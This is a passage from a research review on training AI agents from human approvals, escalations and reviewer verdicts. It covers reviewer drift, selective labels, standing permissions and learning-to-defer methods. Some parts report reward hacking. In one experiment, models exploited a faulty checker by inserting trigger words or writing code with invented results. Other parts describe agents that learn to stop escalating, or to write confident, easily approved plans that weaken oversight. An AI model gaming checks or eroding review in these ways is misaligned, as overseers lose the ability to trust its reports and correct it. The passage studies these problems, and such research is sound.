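Only 47.9% of the complaints in the real conversations contained something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The researchers had to discard the rest before running the test because they were personal, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan.

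Feedback that helps a model repair one answer does not necessarily help train it to do better in general. Liu and colleagues also trained Vicuna on answers that a stronger model had rewritten to address users' complaints. Vicuna's scores rose on a set of short questions but fell to 24.5 and 23.4 on the difficult requests. Training it on answers that the stronger model wrote without seeing the complaints raised its scores on both tests. A language model did the scoring, so the bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe may explain part of the difference.

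A bare approval or rejection contains even less information than a complaint. Asking reviewers for reasons would at least record what was wrong with an action, but in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected less often when rejecting required extra typing.

### Do large batches solve the problem?

Jackson and colleagues, who train Cursor's coding agent on user reactions, write that the method "is noisy and requires large batches to see progress". The Claude Code figures give a rough idea of how large a batch might have to be. With 100 verdicts on dangerous commands and 100 on routine ones, the gap between 86.4% and 97% approval is almost three times its standard error, so a model could detect it fairly reliably. But if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, collecting 100 dangerous examples takes about 100,000 prompts. A large company can do that quickly, while a refund shop may need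 years.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give theoretical support for relying on large amounts of data. They define J as the approval rate for good actions minus the approval rate for bad ones, which is 0.97 − 0.864 = 0.106 in the example. In their model of reinforcement learning, the share p of bad actions changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, bad actions die out, and noise only slows the process. If J is below zero, they take over. The formula also implies that rare mistakes are slow to disappear, because p² is tiny when p is 1 in 1,000.

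Experiments support the direction of this result better than its prediction of an equal outcome. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which Rad and colleagues trained a model to write code with J at 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful approvals, compared with 20.8 under correct rewards. In another experiment in the review, a model learned mathematics almost as well as usual when researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, but a different model collapsed at 30%.

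J is also an average over all bad actions. If reviewers approve hidden double payments as often as ordinary refunds, J is zero for those payments, and their decisions can't teach the agent to avoid them, however large the batch. Large batches compensate for reviewer errors when the errors are random, or when they depend only on whether the action was actually good or bad and the developer allows for that.

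Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals with a deliberately faulty checker, to test what happens when its errors follow a pattern. Random errors only delayed learning. So did wrongly rejecting answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Wrongful approvals were worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, as the model began to write code with invented results instead of doing the calculation.

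The checker made few errors at first, but the models learned to produce more of the answers it wrongly accepted. A larger batch would not have corrected this, because those answers were rewarded consistently. Human reviewers are less predictable than a keyword check, which may limit the damage, because in the same experiments the models did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

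## Do reviewers' standards change as they keep reviewing?

Reviewer drift is a change over time in what the same reviewer approves. For example, a reviewer who approves 97% of routine commands this month may approve 99% or 90% of them three months from now. Drift matters for training because a log usually covers months.

### Seven months of code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the early and late reviews of each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Together, these people wrote 11,429 reviews for public GitHub projects over about seven months in 2025.

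These people approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews, more than half even in the last tenth, were comments without a verdict, which partly explains why the approval rate is so much lower than the 97% for Claude Code's prompts. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

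The reviewers also left 22% fewer inline comments (notes on particular lines of code) per review, down from 1.01 to 0.79.

In the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about everything. This comparison covers groups of reviewers because too few individuals had enough reviews of both kinds to track separately. The agents' later pull requests were also no shorter than the earlier ones, so reviewers were not just approving smaller changes.

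### Justified trust, workload or habit?

Yu and colleagues weigh three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code is usually sound. They may have had too much to review and approved to clear the backlog. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely after many harmless pull requests.

The rise in approval may be partly justified. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If some of that suspicion was excessive, part of the later rise in approval corrected it. The agents also received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved.

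The evidence that workload changes reviewers' standards is weaker. The median wait between opening a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a longer queue. But Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between waiting time and approval (0.08).

They favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because of how the number of comments changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate barely moved wrote about as many as before. Across all reviewers, the correlation between the change in approval and the change in comments was −0.556. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more often but still inspect the code as closely.

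That argument is weaker because the number of comments depends on how many problems there are to find as well as on effort. A careful reviewer would write fewer comments if the code got better. The two measures also overlap, since a reviewer who used to leave comments without a verdict and now approves will raise the approval rate and probably lower the comment count, even if they read just as carefully.

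The study has no measure of code quality, and without one the explanations cannot be separated. Let g be the share of pull requests that are good, a the approval rate for good ones and b the approval rate for bad ones. Then:

approval rate = g × a + (1 − g) × b

The study measured only the overall approval rate, which rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers began by approving 50% of good pull requests (a) and 10% of bad ones (b). If they kept to those standards, the share of good pull requests would have grown from 45% to 81%. But if the code did not improve at all, reviewers could have produced the same rise by approving both good and bad pull requests 14.5 percentage points more often.

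Yu and colleagues tried to get around this by testing whether a reviewer's experience or the calendar date better predicted approval, and found that experience did. However, experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the test could not separate them well. People who reviewed several agents' work became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts. This suggests that the reviewers changed, although all three agents could have improved at once. The paper's practical advice, such as rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, makes most sense if habit is at least part of the cause.

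Reviewers who approve more freely may also oversee the agent in a different way. According to CFA UK, a society of investment professionals that summarised Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so a log that recorded only approvals would make them look careless.

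### Standards that form during the work

Some people do not know their own standards until they have seen a fair amount of output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out names and other entities from 100 tweets. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Others thought of new requirements when they saw new types of bad answers. The researchers call this change in standards criteria drift.

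The loosened rule is more worrying for training, because the model's usual behaviour had become part of the standard for judging it. A refund reviewer who sees the agent pay back shipping fees every day may start to regard that as normal. Consistent grades are not necessarily a good sign either, since one participant twice gave a bad grade to match earlier grades rather than because the output seemed bad. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and asks whether people are refining their criteria or just reacting to the particular outputs in front of them.

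Reviewers' standards can also drift because they are learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled techniques of social influence, such as pressure or flattery, in written dialogues. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Because the texts were identical, any change came from the people. The code-review study lacks this comparison.

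The labels changed considerably. Psychologists and communication experts found more techniques the second time (2.29 per text, up from 2.06), while parents, teachers and adolescents found slightly fewer. Written answers generally became more detailed, even though the average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. A falling review time in a log may therefore reflect practice as well as carelessness. Markiewicz and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not show directly that the later labels were more accurate. However, the change in labels noticeably affected the models trained on them.

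### When bad proposals become rare

As an agent improves, its mistakes become rarer, which may make reviewers miss a larger share of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's team in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. If reviewers missed bad actions at the same rates and almost never rejected good ones, an approval would at first reduce the odds that an action was bad to 7% of their previous value, but later only to 30%.

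*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on searchers' ability to tell targets from everything else, but it made them want much more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. That average is probably too high, since smaller studies reported larger effects, but the direction was consistent and professionals were not reliably different from novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the misses to drifting attention.

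People can also become stricter when bad cases become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had participants act as members of an ethics board and decide on 240 proposals for scientific studies. Partway through, the researchers made unethical proposals rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In a simpler version with coloured dots, participants widened their definition of "blue" as blue dots became rarer, even when the researchers told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

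Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. People who keep learning, after each decision, that the case was harmless come to expect harmless cases. Caruso and colleagues suggest that without that feedback, people who keep finding nothing start to doubt their idea of what they are looking for and widen it. In visual searches, though, removing feedback usually weakens the bias towards answering "nothing there" but doesn't reverse it.

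A refund reviewer both judges borderline cases, such as whether a scuffed box counts as "unused", and looks for hidden problems, such as a double payment. Reviewers rarely learn whether an approval was right, but months without a complaint may serve as feedback. The same person could plausibly become stricter about scuffed boxes and worse at spotting double payments, with little change in the overall approval rate.

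### Loss of skill and tiredness

Reviewers can also lose the ability to judge. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) build on this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight needs. If the agent has handled nearly every refund for a year, its reviewers may no longer remember how card companies reverse a payment, and newer staff may never have learned.

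Telling reviewers who have lost skill to be stricter would not help much, because they would reject more good refunds along with the bad ones. The position paper gathers findings from other fields, including reports of declining skill and critical thinking among people who use AI heavily. It does not measure how the performance of individual agent reviewers changes over months, so skill loss is a reasonable worry but has not yet been observed to cause drift in approval logs.

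Reviewers' standards can also shift within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The radiologists raised more false alarms later in the morning, whereas Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Tiredness makes verdicts less reliable but does not always push them towards approval.

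### What drift does to the training data

Suppose the refund shop's agent behaves identically in March and June. For customers who return goods too late, it proposes a full refund half the time and store credit the other half. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Proposals approved | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 768 of 800 | 768 of 800 |
| Late returns, full refund | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
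| Late returns, store credit | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| All proposals | 87.8% | 91.8% |

Only the reviewers' attitude to late refunds has changed. They would probably reject a refund in March for a coffee machine returned on day 42 and approve the same refund in June, so the same action gets opposite labels. A model that isn't given the date treats the disagreement as noise and learns an average approval rate of 60%, which wasn't the actual rate in either month.

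What the agent learns depends on which months of data the developer uses. With both months weighted equally, store credit has a higher approval rate for late returns than a full refund, 70% to 60%. With June alone, the full refund has the higher rate, 80% to 70%, and the agent learns to propose what the March reviewers usually refused. Developers often have good reasons to favour recent data, since products and policies change. In this example, the full refund has the higher rate once June counts more than three times as much as March.

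The approval rate also rises by four points, which would look like a better agent on a dashboard. If the developer retrains on June's logs and the new agent proposes full refunds for all 200 late returns, reviewers with June's standards will approve 160 of them. Overall approval then reaches 92.8%, which again looks like an improvement, although the March reviewers would have refused 120 of those refunds. Mitchell and colleagues treat a falling rate of disagreement as a possible sign that reviewers are giving in. They add that training could reinforce this, because tired reviewers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and the next agent learns to write more of them.

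The June reviewers may still be right. The shop might have decided to be generous with late returns, in which case the March labels are out of date and the developer should drop them. The verdicts look the same whether or not the shop changed its policy, so the developer needs a record of when the policy changed, or new verdicts on old cases.

Drift causes a separate problem for an agent that is learning when to escalate. The standard method trains on all the reviewer's past decisions without regard to their order, and so assumes a fixed accuracy. Mou and colleagues show that if accuracy changes, the best rule has to change with it:

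escalate case x at time t if P_t(reviewer is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time in the morning and 75% in the afternoon. If each half of the day has the same number of cases, the reviewer averages 82.5%. That beats the model, so a rule that ignores time escalates everything and gets 82.5% right. Escalating only in the morning and leaving the afternoon to the model gets 85% right. In simulations with images, chest X-rays and hate speech, Mou and colleagues did better than the standard method by giving the model a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were correct. A refund log has no such record unless somebody checks the reviewer's verdicts afterward.

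## What is missing when only some actions are reviewed?

Even a reviewer who never tires or changes standards judges only the actions that reach review. The log therefore has selective labels, meaning that labels exist only for the cases an earlier decision picked out. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as an example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a researcher wants to train a model to predict who will fail to return to court. Court records show whether released defendants came back, but not whether jailed defendants would have. The released defendants aren't a random sample, because judges try to release people they consider safe.

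This also makes it hard to test whether a model would do better than the judges. Judges make millions of these decisions a year, so there is plenty of data, but Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that the data come from the judges' own past choices. If the model would release someone the judge jailed, no record shows what would have happened after the release. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same obstacle for AI systems in general, since the data used to evaluate a new system usually come from the process it is meant to improve.

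An agent's log has two kinds of gaps. A rejected action has a verdict but no outcome, so nobody finds out whether the blocked refund would have caused trouble. An action that runs without review, like the $18 refund in entry 4, has no verdict. Missing verdicts matter more for a developer who trains on approvals, and actions without verdicts can make up most of a log. Reviewing everything is often impossible. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when the company had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

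### How cases get picked for review

How missing labels affect a model depends on how cases are chosen for review. If an agent hands over only the cases it is unsure about, its confident mistakes never get a label, and there can be many of them. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers to measure confidence. On a set of medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. A system that sent a person only the questions with some disagreement would collect no labels on the unanimous answers, even though about one in five was wrong.

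Fixed rules, such as the shop's limit on the size of a refund, are easier to understand because anyone can read them, but they apply without exception. If one customer claims a refund for the same phone case every week, each claim is under the limit and goes through without review, so the log never records a verdict on that kind of fraud.

With a rule or a confidence threshold, the log can at least contain the reason for each review. The approval rates for the kinds of case that people did review are then still usable, and a developer can see which kinds are missing. That is no longer true when a person picks cases using information that the log doesn't contain. Suppose a support worker talks to customers by phone and escalates mostly when someone sounds evasive. These invented figures cover 1,000 refunds that look identical in the log:

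| | Customer sounded evasive | Customer did not | All refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds proposed | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 (10%) |
| Sent to a reviewer | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Wrong among those sent | 48 | 4 | 52 (21.7%) |

Even if the reviewer judges every case correctly, a model trained on the verdicts will estimate the error rate at 21.7%, more than twice the true rate. More data won't help, because the worker will keep choosing cases for review in the same way. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this situation but, without further assumptions, can give only a range of possible values.

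### Standing permissions and bypassed prompts

Users of coding agents exempt many actions from review through their settings. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users (49.5% in June 2026) have a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

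A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts bypassed. About 62% of users have used this bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

These figures count users and sessions, so they don't measure the share of commands that a person sees. That share may be lower than the session figure suggests, since an agent working without interruptions can run more commands in a session. Experienced users also approve everything automatically more often than new users do. Relative to how much they use the tool, beginners contribute more verdicts than experienced users, who may be better at recognising a dangerous command.

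Auto mode, in which a second model checks actions in place of the user, again changes which actions the user reviews. According to Anthropic, Claude may ask the user for permission after this model blocks an action, and ordinary prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The remaining human verdicts will mostly concern actions the second model blocked and will contain very little about those it allowed, including the dangerous ones it missed.

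### Errors that prevent their own correction

Gaps in the labels do more harm when past labels determine which cases get reviewed next. Saketos and colleagues study a system that receives answers from a language model, each with a confidence level, and either gives the answer to the user or sends the question to a queue of experts. The system finds out whether an answer was right only after an expert has finished with the question, so it gets no labels for the answers it gives to users. It has to estimate from the labels it does get how accurate the model is at each confidence level.

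Suppose that answers at one level are right 70% of the time, a wrong answer costs $100 and a review costs $25. An unreviewed answer then carries an expected loss of $30, so every one of them is worth reviewing. The system doesn't know the 70%, however, and estimates it from five reviews. If at least four of the five answers were right, the estimated loss is $20 or less and the system stops asking. The chance of this is:

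5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.528

About 53% of the time, the system stops the reviews and gets no more labels at this level. Its estimate stays at 80% or 100%, and each answer costs $5 more on average than a review would have, or $50,000 over 10,000 answers. An estimate that starts too low doesn't cause this loss, because the reviews continue and correct it. If the system recalculates after every further review and stops as soon as the average reaches 75%, the chance that it eventually stops rises to about 80%.

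The experiments by Saketos and colleagues show how large the resulting losses get. They measured each method's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of the best possible policy. A wrong answer counted as 1 and a review as 0.25, with a small penalty for waiting. On the medical questions, a method that relied on the plain average had an excess loss of 234 after 10,000 questions and 2,360 after 100,000. This loss grew in proportion to the number of questions, as expected when nothing corrects a mistake. Over the same range, the excess loss of a method that used a pessimistic estimate rose from 52 to 100.

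The results of the plain-average method depended heavily on luck in the early reviews. The researchers ran it 100 times on a set of mathematics problems with another small model. The share of questions it sent to experts ranged from 15% to 31%, and its extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658. Runs that sent fewer questions to experts tended to have a higher extra cost.

The pessimistic method replaces the average with the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. This is the smallest q for which

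n × [h ln(h/q) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T

where n is the number of completed reviews at that confidence level, h is the share of those answers that were right, and T is the total number of questions the system will handle. With four right out of five and T at 100,000, q is only 1.6%, so the system keeps asking. Leaving the queue aside, even an unbroken run of correct answers would have to reach 49 before q passed 75%. The estimate now errs on the low side, which leads to more reviews, and those supply the labels that correct it.

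On the mathematics problems with the larger model, the cautious method had a slightly higher total cost than the plain average over the first 10,000 questions (130 against 108), but a much lower one by 100,000 (421 against 1,058). As the queue for expert review grows, the method accepts less accurate answers, and when the queue is full it can't send any answers for review.

The paper assumes that the experts are always right, which is a much bigger assumption for permission prompts than for exam questions with an answer key. If reviewers instead approved 97% of right answers and 86.4% of wrong ones, as in the earlier Claude Code example, they would approve about 94% of a set of answers of which only 70% were right. The pessimistic estimate would typically pass 75% after a little over 100 reviews, and the system would stop asking, just as it did with the plain average. Using a pessimistic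 estimate reduces the risk from having too few labels but doesn't correct wrong ones. The paper also assumes that accuracy at each level stays constant, so an update to the model could make old labels misleading.

Some kinds of case may never be reviewed at all. Lykouris and Weng construct an example in which a platform receives text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. A text post stays up 96 times as long as a video, so a wrong decision about one has a larger total effect, and the reviewers' time goes to text. The algorithm in the example is optimistic about how useful it would be to review each kind of post, yet it almost certainly never sends a video to a person. Without labels, its estimate of the harm from videos stays at zero, and the platform leaves them all up.

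The algorithm fails because it counts only a review's benefit to the post being reviewed, when a label on one video would also improve decisions about every later video. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a priority queue for kinds of post whose harmfulness is still uncertain. The queue holds one post at a time. Methods that use a fixed set of past cases to learn when to defer do not require choosing which cases to label, because the labels already exist.

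### Correcting for the review probability

If every kind of action has some chance of review, a developer can correct for the uneven selection with inverse-probability weighting. An action that had a 1 in 10 chance of review counts as ten actions, and one that was certain to get a review counts as one. In symbols:

estimated share of wrong actions = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / e(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the reviewed actions, and N is the number of all actions, reviewed or not. The value of yᵢ is 1 if action i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and e(xᵢ) is the probability that an action with recorded features xᵢ is reviewed.

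Suppose the refund shop handles 9,000 small refunds, of which 5% are wrong, and 1,000 large ones, of which 20% are wrong. The true error rate is 650 in 10,000, or 6.5%. The shop reviews all the large refunds and a random tenth of the small ones, and finds 200 mistakes among the large and 45 among the small. The raw error rate among reviewed refunds is 245 in 1,900, or 12.9%. Weighting counts each of the 45 mistakes ten times, which gives (450 + 200) ÷ 10,000, the correct 6.5%.

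The correction becomes unreliable as the review probability falls. If the shop reviews only nine of the 9,000 small refunds, there is a 63% chance that all nine are fine, which makes the estimate 2%. If one is wrong, it counts as 1,000 mistakes and the estimate is 12%.

If the shop never reviews small refunds, the formula would divide by zero. The log shows 200 wrong refunds but has no verdict on the 9,000 unreviewed ones, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, notes that filling such gaps takes evidence or assumptions from outside the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that it is often unrealistic to require every case to have a non-zero chance of being labeled when people's decisions determine which labels exist, since some offenders, for example, are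 ineligible for bail. Similarly, a command that matches a standing permission has no chance of reaching a person unless someone sends a random share of all actions to review.

The review probability also has to be right. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) sets this probability in its simulations, so it is known, but points out that in practice people must estimate it. A developer who wrote the escalation rule can calculate it. When a person chose the cases for reasons the log doesn't record, an estimate from the recorded features can be badly wrong. In the example of the evasive customers, the estimate from the log is 24% for each of the 1,000 refunds. Weighting the 52 mistakes by 1 ÷ 0.24 gives 217 wrong refunds, or 21.7%, which is the same figure the weighting was supposed to correct.

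One test with a known answer suggests that weighting can leave most of the distortion in place. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measures how faithfully a language model's written reasoning reflects the way it reaches its answers. The true score over all problems was 50.7%, and using only the problems the model solved made it look about seven points higher. Weighting the problems by the estimated chance of a correct answer, given the number of steps involved, removed 23% or 34% of the gap, depending on how the researchers estimated that chance. The number of steps was probably too crude a guide to which problems the model would solve.

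### Why silence is not approval

The easiest way to fill in the missing verdicts is to count every unreviewed action as approved. In the shop that never reviews small refunds, this would add 9,000 positive labels to the 1,000 real verdicts, and 450 of the new labels would be attached to wrong refunds. Every unreviewed refund would get the same label, whether it was right or wrong.

When a user grants a standing permission, they approve a kind of command before seeing the individual commands. The permission is evidence of what the user expected, and it counts only once, however often the agent relies on it. If a developer copies that approval onto 5,000 later commands, the training data will appear to contain 5,000 separate judgments.

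When customers don't complain, that is some evidence that the agent acted well, since a bad action may eventually lead to a complaint. But customers are much more likely to complain about a refund that is too small than one that is too large. If the shop treats every refund without a complaint as a good one, it will teach the agent to overpay.

The absence of an escalation can be informative when people have examined the case and chosen not to escalate it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) observes that some labels are missing because experts consistently make the same decision, and proposes learning from that agreement. If several experienced clerks read every refund request and none ever escalates the return of an unopened phone case within 30 days, such refunds are probably fine. The same can't be inferred about refunds that went through because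 of a spending limit, a confidence threshold or a bypassed prompt, since no clerk read them. Even careful clerks can agree and be wrong if they all lack the same information, such as what the card company has already repaid.

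## What can an agent learn from the cases it hands to people?

When an agent escalates a case, it can learn from the reviewer's answer how to settle similar cases and whether asking was worthwhile. Machine-learning researchers study both under the name "learning to defer". The mathematics is well developed, but it requires information that an escalation log usually lacks.

### The loss and the rule

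A system that learns to defer has a predictor, which gives an answer such as "approve" or "reject", and a hand-over rule, which decides whether to use that answer or ask a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer as an improvement on systems that hand over a case whenever the model is unsure. In the paper's example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. The older kind of system would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, it may be better to use the model's uncertain answer.

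Training therefore has to charge for the reviewer's mistakes as well as the model's. With a fixed cost for each review, the loss that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use for a single case is:

loss = (1 − r) × [h ≠ y] + r × ([m ≠ y] + c)

Here y is the right answer, h is the model's answer, m is the reviewer's answer, and r is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it does not. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The penalty for a review, c, is a fraction of the penalty for a mistake.

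On average, keeping case x costs 1 − P(h = y | x), and handing it over costs 1 − P(m = y | x) + c. The best rule follows directly:

defer case x if P(m = y | x) − c ≥ P(h = y | x)

If a review costs a twentieth as much as a mistake, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time is worth asking when the model's chance of being right is 85% or less. If the reviewer is never wrong, the rule simplifies to escalating when p × L is greater than c, where p is the model's chance of being wrong, L is the cost of a mistake and c is the cost of a review.

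This loss jumps between values, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag give the model an extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary answers, and train it on a smoother loss:

−log π(y | x) − [m = y] log π(defer | x)

Training on each example raises the model's probability for the right answer, and if the reviewer was also right, it raises the probability for "defer" too. Suppose 60% of refund requests of a certain kind should be approved, and the reviewer judges 90% of all these requests correctly. With enough data, the model's probabilities settle at 47% for "defer", 32% for "approve" and 21% for "reject". The model defers because that option has the highest probability. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss gives the best rule when reviews are free, provided the model is flexible enough.

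A developer can train the predictor together with the rule that decides which cases to hand over, which lets the predictor concentrate on cases that the reviewer handles badly. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, warn that such a predictor is useless on the cases it normally hands over, so the system breaks down when the reviewers are unavailable. A developer can instead train the predictor first and the rule afterwards. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, show that the maximum loss in performance from training them separately shrinks as the predictor becomes more flexible relative to the rule. For an agent built on a large language model, the loss would probably be small.

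### What the training data must contain

Each training example needs the case, the reviewer's answer and the right answer. A log normally supplies only the first two, so the right answer has to come from somewhere else, such as the accounts department discovering that the card company had already repaid a customer. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that an expert's reliability can be judged only against a consistent source of truth.

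The reviewer's answers also have to cover a fair sample of cases, including those the model would have settled alone. Leitão and colleagues, some of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, give the example of analysts who review perhaps 5% of purchases, mostly those hardest for the model to classify. A developer could train another model to predict what the analysts would have decided about the rest, but its training data would consist mostly of unusually difficult purchases, while most of its predictions would be about ordinary ones. For the same reason, a system that has learned to defer can't simply be retrained on its own log.

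Finally, the standard methods assume that the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. In a public set of image labels, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. All nine had passed the dataset's attention checks.

Few real datasets meet all these conditions. Madras and colleagues partly simulated their human decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate, and Mou and colleagues simulated their drifting experts. The experiments therefore show that the methods can work when the conditions hold, but not that they work with a company's own reviewers.

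### When the reviewer's answer counts as the truth

A developer who has only the log may treat the reviewer's verdict as the correct answer. The verdict m then equals the correct answer y in every example, so even a careless reviewer appears perfect. With the smoother loss, the agent learns to give "defer" a probability of 50% in every case. No ordinary answer can get a higher probability, so the agent escalates almost everything.

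Charging for reviews prevents this but creates another problem. The rule now compares 1 − c with the model's chance of predicting the verdict, so the agent hands over cases on which the reviewer is unpredictable, whether or not the reviewer judges them well. The refund shop might have three kinds of case, with a review again costing a twentieth as much as a mistake. All the figures are invented:

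| | Damaged goods | Card disputes | Late returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds that are due | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| What the reviewer does | Studies photos that the agent can't open | Approves 97%, whatever the facts | Approves half, at random |
| Reviewer is right | 95% | 31% | 50% |
| Model can be right alone | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Best policy | Hand over | Model rejects | Model rejects |
| Model can match the verdict | 59% | 97% | 50% |
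| Policy learned from verdicts | Hand over | Model approves | Hand over |

The learned policy handles only damaged goods correctly. In card disputes, the agent can predict the reviewer's approval so well that it stops asking and pays the refunds itself, although 70% of them are not owed. It also sends every late return to someone who is guessing.

With equal numbers of each kind, the best policy has an average loss of 16.7 per 100 cases, counting each mistake as 1 and each review as 0.05. The policy learned from verdicts has an average loss of 45. Measured against the verdicts, its loss is only 4.3, so the system would look very good to the developer. More verdicts from the same reviewer would not reveal the problem.

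A wrong answer from a person has already led a self-driving car to break the law. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. There was no collision. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the report in March.

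The car had stopped correctly and sent the worker a sensible question. A developer who treated the worker's reply as correct would train the next model that a bus with its stop arms out has no active signals. The developer might not catch the error from a log of outcomes, because the trip continued without a crash. The NTSB could tell that the reply was wrong because it had video that did not depend on the worker. Its report does not explain the worker's mistake or indicate that Waymo trains on such replies.

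The question was also about a known weakness. Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December after Texas officials counted at least 19 cases that school year in which one of them had illegally driven past a school bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). A developer most wants to learn from cases like these, and a wrong label does the most harm in them.

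### Methods that need less

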